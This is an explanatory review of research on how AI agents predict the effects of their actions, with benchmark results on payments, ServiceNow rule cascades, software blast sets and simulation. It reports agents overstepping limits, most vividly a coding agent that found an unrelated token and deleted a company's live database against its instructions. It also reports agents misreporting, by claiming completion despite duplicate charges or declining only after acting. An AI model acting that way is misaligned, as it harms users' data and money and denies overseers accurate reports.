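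Agents stopped properly in 59.9% of the runs in which they should have stopped. In another 17.8%, they avoided the harmful action but never clearly told the user that they had stopped or why. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), they took the action and then wrote a message declining the task, which Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*. This was most common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1% and 8.6% of their runs on tasks that involved changing something.

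In one case, a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before raising the problem. The user had then already lost the original seat, and may not realise it even if the agent truthfully reports that the rebooking could not go ahead. The agent could have avoided this by checking the new booking before cancelling the old one.

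### A payment that may have gone through

An agent may also not know whether its last action worked. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer $80 and the payment service doesn't reply in time. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the charge may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout message in each case. If it gives up, the shop may never receive the money, but if it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

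The obvious check is to list the customer's recent charges. If the $80 charge is there, the agent can move on. If it isn't, the request may still be pending, in which case a second attempt would charge the customer twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't ensure exactly one charge without a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. If the request was lost, the agent has to retry to finish the job. Suppose it does so within a time *T* of the timeout, and a completed charge takes a time *λ* to appear in the list. If the original request was only delayed and arrives more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, the agent sees the same thing before retrying as it would if the request had been lost. It therefore retries, and the customer pays twice.

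Payment companies such as Stripe solve this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to a request. The service makes at most one charge per key and returns the original result for any repeated request. The agent can safely retry with the same key until it gets a reply. If the agent creates a new key for the retry, the service treats the retry as a new charge.

Li tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and other work, only some of which accepted keys. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7) repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's mai-code-1.1-flash, repeated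 it in 18%.

When the request was still on its way, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of their runs ended with a duplicate. The agent received an ordinary success message in these double-delivery runs, so only a key sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate. All these rates come from runs with a deliberately introduced fault, so they don't estimate how often agents charge real customers twice.

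In tests with four of the models, Li made every service accept keys. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Agents did worse with a check that gave incomplete information than with no check. The strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they could not look up, compared with about 30% of those they could look up but could not protect with a key. They usually asked a human operator about actions they could not look up, and the operator could find out what had happened. For actions they could look up, they trusted a list that did not yet show the pending request. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so users would rarely have learned of the mistake from them.

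### When reading a record removes an option

Free information normally can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice exceptions. Zhang wrote 60 short stories in which the agent can read some records and then travel back in time to change what happened. Under one rule, reading has no effect on what the agent can change. Under the other, the agent can no longer change any fact it has read.

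In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was loaded onto a van and the troupe goes to the correct gate. The head has a 30% chance of having been loaded, but the agent can go back and load it. The agent can learn the correct gate from a notice. It can also look at a photo taken after the van left, which shows whether the head is still in the hall. Under one rule, reading has no effect, so the photo is harmless. Under the other, if the photo shows the head still in the hall, which has a 70% chance of happening, the agent can no longer load it. The agent is then certain to succeed if it reads only the notice and loads the head, but looking at the photo first cuts its chance of success to 30%.

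In the 30 stories with a trap like the photo, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o mini in 72%. Sonnet succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 91% for the best possible strategy.

Most of the models seem to have understood the rule. After reading a record that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change, and when Sonnet did, it nearly always predicted that the attempt would fail. But they had not considered this consequence before reading the record. A note under every record warned that reading it could make some changes impossible. The note didn't identify the harmful record, but it cut the rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The note did not help GPT-4o mini.

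Time travel is an artificial example, and most database searches don't change the agent's options. Zhang's more ordinary examples are a message that sends a read receipt and a laboratory test that uses up the only sample. An agent could make a similar mistake by opening a single-use link.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, acted on a guess and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote before the company got its data back.

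According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

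The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command with the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion happened on a Friday. On Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that could not find their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

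When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." It said that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume. It also said that it had broken an instruction against destructive commands and should have asked first. This explanation is the only direct evidence of what the agent assumed, and a model can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't describe what caused the action.

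Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an instruction that failed to limit the agent to staging. But by Crane's account, the agent itself decided on the deletion and looked for the access it needed, so a clearer instruction about where to work might not have prevented it.

Crane blamed Cursor for safeguards that did not work and Railway for allowing the deletion so easily. Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular projects or environments. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious and that PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane later said that keeping a key to the live system on a company computer had been PocketOS's own mistake.

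Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect immediately. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this to another customer, whose volume had been deleted on April 13, and quoted documentation that warned of permanent loss. The agent could have read the documentation, learned that the command was irreversible, and asked Crane whether to go ahead.

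On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software.

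## Why do agents miss effects that spread through connected systems?

Business software often has rules that automatically change other records when one record changes. An agent that makes the first change can look up the records it knows about, but the tool's reply rarely includes the rules or what they did. Gupta and colleagues built the World of Workflows benchmark to test how agents handle these hidden effects.

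### Two success messages

In the earlier equipment example, suppose an employee has security clearance 3 and holds three items that need only clearance 1. The agent has to assign a laptop and a phone, which both require clearance 3. Company policy forbids giving anyone an item above their clearance.

1. The agent assigns the laptop, which the policy allows, and receives a success message.
2. The employee now has four items. A hidden rule lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three, so it drops to 2.
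3. The drop triggers another rule, which takes away every item that the new clearance doesn't cover. The employee loses the laptop.
4. The agent assigns the phone and receives another success message. The assignment breaks the policy, because the employee's clearance is now 2.
5. The employee has four items again, so the same two rules lower the clearance to 1 and take away the phone.

The employee ends up with the original three items and a clearance of 1, but the agent could reasonably report that it delivered a laptop and a phone. The agent might have noticed the problem if it had reread the employee's record after the first assignment, but nothing in the reply indicated that it should.

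### The benchmark and its results

World of Workflows runs on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT support, equipment and staff records. The copy contains more than 4,000 business rules (scripts that run when a record changes) and 55 active workflows (longer processes that can involve several systems).

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent has to complete a job of about 13 actions without breaking a stated constraint, such as "Flagged articles should not be published." In another 50, the model gets a finished session and has to identify which action broke which constraint. In 67 tasks, the model predicts the database changes that a series of actions will cause, and in the other 67 it infers the actions from the changes.

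Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs twice, once with the agent seeing only ordinary tool replies and once with it also seeing a log of every database change after each action. The table gives the percentage of jobs completed and the percentage completed without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Completed, replies only | Without a violation, replies only | Completed, with log | Without a violation, with log |
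|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

There were 50 jobs, so 2% is one job. Gemini 3 Pro completed 19 jobs using ordinary replies and broke a constraint in 16 of them. The agents generally did not try to undo violations. Some jobs were impossible to complete within the constraints. The instructions told the agents to report such jobs, but no model correctly identified them.

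### Is this "dynamics blindness"?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that leading models have "dynamics blindness", meaning that they consistently fail to predict the invisible, cascading side effects of their actions. The agents did miss these effects, but it is less clear that they were unable to predict them, because nothing they were shown would have let them work out the rules. Even an expert in ServiceNow could not deduce that a fourth piece of equipment lowers an employee's clearance. The expert would have to read the rule, or notice the drop and investigate.

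The prediction tasks were also very strict. In one example, one update produced 88 logged changes across four tables. A predicted change counted as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all matched, so a model that wrote "0" where the log had "False" got no credit. On average, the models predicted the full list of changes correctly in 5 to 9% of cases. They never did so in questions about a single action, but they received no information about the starting state in those questions.

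In the main text, Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to confusing names with identifiers, such as giving a username where the database expects an internal ID. But their detailed analysis applies this figure only to mistakes in the user ID field, in tasks where models worked backwards to the actions. This confusion is a weakness in an agent that has to fill in such fields, but it has little to do with predicting how effects spread.

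Giving agents the change log raised the share of jobs completed without a violation by a factor of roughly two to seven, so missing information was clearly part of the problem. But the log doesn't show the rules themselves, and even with it the best model failed 70% of the time.

Models also struggled to use long logs. When a finished session contained one violation, the models tested identified it 70 to 80% of the time with the log and 10 to 20% of the time without it. Across all 50 sessions, including those with several violations, accuracy with the log was only 24 to 42%. Sessions with several violations averaged 109,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about twice as long as those with one.

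### Giving models the rules

A cleaner test gives a model the rules before it predicts. Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* with a benchmark called CascadeBench. They invented database tables that no model could have seen in training, then wrote chains of three to seven business rules that a single action would set off. They ran each action on a live ServiceNow system to see what it changed.

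They scored predictions by *intersection over union*, the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes in the prediction and the log combined. If an action causes 10 changes and a model predicts 8, of which 6 are right, there are 12 distinct changes and the score is 6/12, or 50%. The table compares models with no rules, models that could look up rules with a query tool, and models with the relevant rules in the prompt.

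| Model | No rules | Rules looked up | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |

Leaving the rules out of the prompt mainly hurt predictions of changes that spread to other tables. On an easier measure, which scores only the choice of columns that change and not their new values, models without the rules scored 56 to 60% for the table the action targeted and 0 to 4% for changes that spread to other tables. With the rules in the prompt, they scored 64 to 70% on those changes.

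Poor reasoning explains much of the remaining error. Nair and colleagues examined by hand two cases in which the model had every relevant rule. It predicted 75 to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules in the chain, but only 4 to 11% of those made by later rules. In one case, where the action was to mark a supplier's invoice as fully matched, the model correctly predicted most of the changes to the purchase order and the new approval request, but missed a later rule that created a record for paying the supplier. When a rule looped through many records in a table, such as every line of an invoice, the model also tended to predict a change to only one. Two cases can't show how common these faults are, but they show that a model can miss later changes even when it has all the rules.

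An agent can look up the rules only if it has permission to read them. Looking them up also helped less on the prediction tasks from World of Workflows, which use real ServiceNow tables. For a single action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 32% to 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 40% to 45%, and GPT-5 from 27% to 29%.

Training on past changes is a weaker substitute because each company writes its own rules. Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% on systems like those it was trained on but about 41% on CascadeBench, although the prompt included the rules in both tests.

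More general warnings may do little. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added labels to tool descriptions to indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can do something destructive. The labels made no measurable difference for any of the eight models tested. Labels like these warn an agent to be careful with a tool, but they don't identify the other records that will change.

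### Newer models, and agents that learn the rules

Newer models have done better on World of Workflows, but still not well. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 20 of the 50 jobs. Plain agents using either GPT-5.6-Terra or GLM-5.3-Flash completed 35% of the jobs without a violation, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20% for Kimi-K3.

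These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 2 to 8%. Each job is worth five percentage points. Three categories of job are impossible to complete safely, and the agent succeeds at those by saying so. If these are three of the benchmark's ten job types, an agent that refused every job would score 30%, so some of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to refuse.

Gao and colleagues also built a harness that learns hidden rules by experiment. After practice jobs, it looks for unexplained changes, proposes rules that could have caused them, and tests each proposal in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, the evidence suggested that the system raised the cost of items above $10,000. Tests with cheaper items ruled this out and showed that the system altered the cost whenever someone created a record. Of the 54 rules the harness collected across the four models, 49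 fully matched the real ones and five lacked some of the conditions.

With the harness, the four models completed 65 to 80% of the jobs without a violation. The harness also tracked the state of the records and blocked actions that broke a known policy, but the learned rules mattered most. When Gao and colleagues removed them, GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 75 to 40%, close to the plain agent's 35%. Removing the state tracking lowered the score by only 10 points, and removing the policy checks lowered it by 5. An agent would need a safe copy of a company's system to learn this way, since its experiments would otherwise cause the side effects it is trying to understand.

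### Blast sets in software

Code has hidden connections too. A coding agent usually works in one repository, the folder that holds a program's code, and runs that repository's tests. Suppose it renames the field `total` to `amount` in the shop's order service and updates all the code and tests there. The tests pass, but a billing program in another repository breaks because it still reads `total`.

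Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, call the components that a change breaks its *blast set*. Formally, each component *v* is either working or broken, and the blast set contains every component whose status changes when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

*B*(*s*, *a*) = { *v* : status of *v* after *a* ≠ status of *v* before *a* }

Testing every component after each change would reveal the blast set, but this is impractical in a large system. The usual alternative is to automatically extract a dependency graph, a map of which components use which interfaces, from the code. A simple method traces the graph back from the changed interface and marks every component that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

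This method wrongly marks components that use the order service but never read `total`, and so would keep working. It also misses *hidden couplings*, real dependencies that the graph leaves out. For instance, a reporting tool might read the order database directly, or a program might fail only because another one has started to respond more slowly. In the simulated systems Su and colleagues tested on, 34.8% of the broken components were reachable only through a connection missing from the graph. That figure depends on how often the researchers chose to leave out each type of connection, so it isn't an estimate for real software.

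A better model cannot remove all of this error if it sees only the graph and the proposed change. Imagine ten companies with identical graphs that all make the same change, and suppose billing breaks at three of them. A model that sees the same input each time has to give the same forecast each time. Its best forecast is a 30% chance of breakage, which has an average squared error of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

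Su and colleagues prove more generally that the expected squared error of any such forecast is at least the variance in outcomes among systems that share the same graph and change. An error below this bound requires other information, such as the billing program's code or the result of an earlier test.

### Learning from changes that were run

Su and colleagues obtained their training data by making changes to a working system and recording what broke. Their software applies a change that passes the edited repository's own tests, then checks the components that depend on it. It restores the system to its exact starting state before trying another change, so any difference in the damage must come from the change itself. Because runs are limited, it can concentrate on parts of the system where the graph has been wrong before. They then trained a small language model to predict the blast set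 from a description of the change and the nearby connections.

They scored the predictions by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of predicted breakages that are real) with recall (the share of real breakages the model predicted). F1 is twice the number of correct predictions, divided by the sum of the numbers of predicted and real breakages. If a change breaks four services and a model names five, including three of the four, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or about 0.67.

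On 90 changes to simulated systems not used in training, following the graph of recorded connections scored 0.431, while the trained language model averaged 0.571. The graph method was still better at finding breakages along those connections, but the trained model found more of the breakages caused by hidden couplings. However, a simple statistical model using features such as the type of change and the number of connections had a higher F1 than the language model. The gain therefore seems to come from learning what usually breaks, which doesn't require a language model. The simulated systems also broke according to rules the researchers wrote, so their failures may be more regular than those in real software.

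Results were weaker on real open-source libraries, where the projects' own tests determined what broke. Among breaking changes that the graph had missed, the trained model had an F1 of 0.198, compared with 0.137 for the graph method. The trained model scored only 0.142 before the researchers added information on how each dependent program used the changed code.

Training on recorded breakages also improved a small coding agent, a 3-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Coder. On the simulated systems, the average number of services left broken per task fell from 0.60 to 0.36, and on real libraries it fell from 0.39 to 0.31. Su and colleagues point out that they did not compare this with ordinary training on coding tasks, which might also have helped. Larger models may have less to gain.

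### When to fix a component and when to check it

Su and colleagues have the model predict the blast set, the components a change will break, many times. They treat the share of predictions that include a component as its chance of breaking. If billing appears in 16 of 64 predictions, its estimated chance is 25%. An agent can use these estimates to decide which components to update before it makes the change.

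Suppose updating billing in advance carries a loss of 1 and leaving it broken carries a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance that billing breaks without the update, the expected loss from not updating it is 10*p*. The agent should therefore update it when 10*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.1.

The agent may also be able to run a test that costs 0.2 and shows whether billing would break. It would then update billing only if necessary, for a total expected cost of 0.2 + *p*. The test is worth buying when this is less than the cost of either alternative:

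0.2 + *p* < 1, so *p* < 0.8

0.2 + *p* < 10*p*, so *p* > 0.2/9, or about 0.022

| Chance of breaking | Leave it | Update it now | Test, then update if needed | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | Leave it |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Test |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Test |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Update it |

A test is most valuable when *p* is 0.1, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between updating billing and leaving it alone. As the price of a test rises, the range of *p* in which it is worth running narrows around 0.1, and it disappears when the price reaches 0.9.

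The rule assumes that tests are accurate, updates always work, and components break independently. But billing and reporting might fail for the same reason. Su and colleagues partly correct for the independence assumption after each test by giving more weight to the predictions that agree with the result. If the test shows that billing is broken, and billing and reporting often appear in the same predictions, the estimated chance of reporting breaking rises too.

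The forecasts also have to be good enough for the thresholds to be useful. Su and colleagues tried the rule on 40 simulated tasks, each scored from a maximum of 1 with deductions for updates, tests and broken services. Without any tests, plans based on the trained model's forecasts scored 0.757, against 0.685 for plans based on the graph. Letting the agent run tests under the rule, with a deduction of 0.01 for each, raised the score only to 0.764. Testing every component scored 0.826, and this still did better than following the rule when the deduction per test was doubled. The rule probably led to too few tests because the forecasts were overconfident. If none of the 64 predictions includes a component, its estimated chance of breaking is zero, so the agent will never test it under the rule.

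### Small errors over many steps

Most jobs involve a series of actions, and one error can spoil the actions that follow. If a job has *N* necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*N*

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that is right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Small mistakes in estimating per-step accuracy also matter. Over 50 steps, an accuracy of 99% gives a 61% chance of a flawless run, but 95% gives only 8%.

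Predictions of database changes also get worse as the number of actions grows. When Nair and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on World of Workflows, it scored 40% for one action but 11% over five. When it could look up the rules, it scored 45% and 20%. The model had to build on its own earlier predictions, whereas an agent at work gets a real reply after every action and has a chance to correct itself.

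The formula leaves out this possibility of recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which a run is clean, contains an uncorrected error, or has failed. Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing failure at each step. If the agent never corrects its errors, only about 11% of runs last 100 steps without failing. With the same error rate but a 50% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 77% do.

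In practice, agents often recover poorly from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own errors and often could not recover after the first one. On household tasks in ALFWorld, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that runs with an early first error succeeded only about 3 to 6% of the time, although some of those tasks may have been harder. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that fully recovered from an error completed more of their tasks, but those that partly recovered did about as well as those that did not recover at all.

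Errors are also often correlated, which the formula ignores. Suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of jobs and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of 69-step jobs perfectly, but the formula predicts only 50%.

Repeated attempts also help less when their errors are correlated. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke a task into tiny steps and corrected errors along the way. This works if the right answer to each step is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. If an agent made three independent attempts at each step, each 99% accurate, and took the majority answer, its chance of completing 69 steps without an error would rise from 50% to about 98%. But if the agent doesn't know that a fourth item lowers an employee's clearance, all three attempts will probably assign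 the phone.

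## Do agents choose better when they can simulate the outcome first?

An agent can use predictions to compare several actions before taking one, which researchers call *look-ahead*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern common to many of these methods. The agent proposes a few actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a scorer rates the predicted results. The agent then takes the action whose predicted result was rated highest. The same language model often performs all three steps, with a different prompt for each.

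Suppose the shop's manager wants to remove the personal data from the inactive accounts but keep the orders for tax purposes. The agent proposes either deleting the accounts or blanking out the names and addresses. From the descriptions alone, it rates deletion 6 out of 9 and blanking 7. If the world model correctly predicts that deletion will also remove the orders, the rating for deletion might fall to 1, and the agent will still blank out the details. But if it wrongly predicts that the orders will stay, the rating might rise to 8. The agent would then delete the accounts and lose the orders, although it would have chosen correctly without the simulation.

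*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a case in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where simulating the outcome led an agent to prefer the wrong action. Llama-3.1-8B had to examine a CD under a desk lamp and was already at the garbage can that held the CD. Without a simulation, it rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can at 6.82. It then simulated going to the garbage can and predicted that it would arrive and find the CD. This raised the rating of that useless move to 7.47, ahead of taking the CD. When given the environment's real reply, "Nothing happens", the model rated the move at only 5.04.

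Look-ahead can still improve results on average. Chen and Chen cite WebDreamer, a method that raised a GPT-4o web agent's success rate from 26% to 37%. According to the survey, WebDreamer's performance declined as it simulated further ahead.

### Why more options can mislead

Considering more candidates gives the agent more chances to find a good action, but also more chances to pick one that the world model overrates. Suppose every candidate is really worth 5, and each predicted score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. With one candidate, the average predicted score is 5. With three, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, so the average predicted score of the agent's choice is

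7/8 × 7 + 1/8 × 3 = 6.5

The action is still worth only 5.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, found this pattern in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and all orders take effect at once. They trained language models to predict the next board, then had an agent use the predictions to choose among up to ten sets of orders. When the model received every player's orders, the agent got better results by comparing more sets, and with ten it did nearly as well as with the game's own rules engine. When the model received only the agent's orders, as it would in a real game, comparing more sets increased the predicted gain but not the real gain.

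Prediction accuracy depended heavily on knowing the other players' orders. A trained Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given all the orders and 20.8% when given only the agent's. An agent working in a shared database has a similar problem if customers and staff change records during the job.

### Giving agents an exact simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on nine vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, benefit from a simulator they can call like any other tool. In four sets of tasks, the agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate rooms from a first-person view, move objects with a robot arm, or push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so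 its predictions were accurate.

Qian and colleagues tested models in three conditions. The models were not told about the simulator, were allowed to use it, or were instructed to use it before acting. For the first two conditions, the table gives average success on the four sets of tasks. It also gives the share of tasks in which a model used the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Success without simulator (%) | Success with optional simulator (%) | Tasks in which it simulated (%) |
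|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5's success rate rose by 12 percentage points on the frozen lake and 8 on Sokoban, but its average rose by one point. Qian and colleagues put the losses at up to 5%, although Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 points. Requiring agents to simulate outcomes made the results even worse.

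The models also answered four sets of visual questions about spatial relationships, with a video generator producing the imagined scenes. Five of the nine models used the generator in fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy barely changed.

Qian and colleagues estimate that the agents misused about 15% of the simulations. Some agents kept replanning or repeated the same actions, and others misread the result. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it rather than compare several possibilities, which might have exposed a mistake. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but a difficult task could cause both the extra simulations and the failure. Each simulation also counts as one of a limited number of steps in the procedure they describe, so some failures may come from having fewer steps left to act.

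None of these tasks involved business software, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost. GPT-5 was among the newest models tested, and its family showed slight gains, so later models might use a simulator better.

### What a model learns from its own simulation

Chen and Chen had software decide when to simulate, instead of leaving that to the model. The software attached a note to every candidate action, and the model rated each action after reading its note. They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions, one of which was impossible in the current state. To determine the correct choice for each decision, they used a planning program that knew where every object was and calculated the shortest route to the goal. The table shows how often three open models chose correctly with different notes.

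| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The true result of another candidate | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |

The models clearly used the notes, since true results helped and mismatched ones hurt. Their own simulations made almost no difference. The benefit from true results contrasts with the findings of Qian and colleagues, whose agents often did worse when accurate predictions were available. One likely reason is that Chen and Chen's software supplied a result for every candidate, so the models didn't have to decide what to simulate or when to stop.

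The most important thing for a simulation to predict correctly was whether the action was possible. Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but the impossible actions they identified were mostly ones they already ranked last, so their simulations repeated information already reflected in their original ratings. When Llama received Qwen's simulations instead of its own, its accuracy was 5 points higher than with no simulations, because Qwen's contained information that Llama lacked.

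True results helped partly because they included information that nobody could have predicted, such as what is inside an unopened drawer. When Chen and Chen removed newly revealed objects from the true results, the larger models' gain fell from about 8 points to 2.5.

Over whole tasks, however, a model's own simulations did help. Qwen completed 81.3% of the household tasks when it rated several candidates without notes, 90.3% when the notes contained its own simulations, and 88.8% when they contained true results. Its simulations were often wrong. When it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time. But notes that only repeated what Qwen had last seen at each place raised success to 87.3%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from reminding the model of facts from its long history. With these reminders, it returned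 less often to places it had already searched.

Gemma's results are less encouraging. It succeeded 77.6% of the time when it took its first choice of action without rating any alternatives. Rating alternatives without simulations lowered its success rate to 70.9%, and adding simulations brought it back up only to 76.9%.

### Training agents to predict

Another approach is to train the agent itself to predict, in the hope that it will then act better without running a separate simulation before each step. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* tests a method of this kind. The model practises next-observation prediction, reasoning about the result before it writes the expected reply. An embedding model, *E*, then turns the predicted and actual replies into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if

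1 − cos(*E*(predicted), *E*(actual)) < *τ*

and 0 otherwise, where *τ* is a fixed threshold. This rewards a correct prediction even if the wording differs. The training uses no examples from experts and no information about whether the agent completed the task.

In ALFWorld, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents that use software tools, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 31.9% to 38.8%, and the share of its tool calls that were invalid, such as calls to made-up tools, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Models also did better when they had this training before ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. They reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

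When the researchers instead trained the models to reproduce the actual reply word for word, success fell to 2.8% in ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ²-Bench. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, also struggled to use what it had learned to make better decisions on τ²-Bench.

These gains alone don't show that better prediction caused better action, because training can change a model in other ways. Che and colleagues examined this in September 2026 by varying the feedback used in training. One version of Qwen2.5-7B learned from the true next observations, another learned from real observations that belonged to different actions, and a third received rewards decided by a coin flip, regardless of its predictions. The table gives the results in ALFWorld when the agents could see a list of permitted actions.

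| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Tasks completed in one attempt (%) | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mismatched observations made the model's predictions much worse but still produced about nine-tenths of the gain in single-attempt success. Even training with coin-flip rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain. Correct observations helped somewhat, mainly by making a single attempt more reliable. But when the agents weren't given the list of permitted actions, the one trained on correct observations completed 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, compared with about 14% for each of the other two trained agents.

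All three kinds of training led the agents to consider more alternatives and get stuck repeating themselves less often. The share of steps spent in such loops fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

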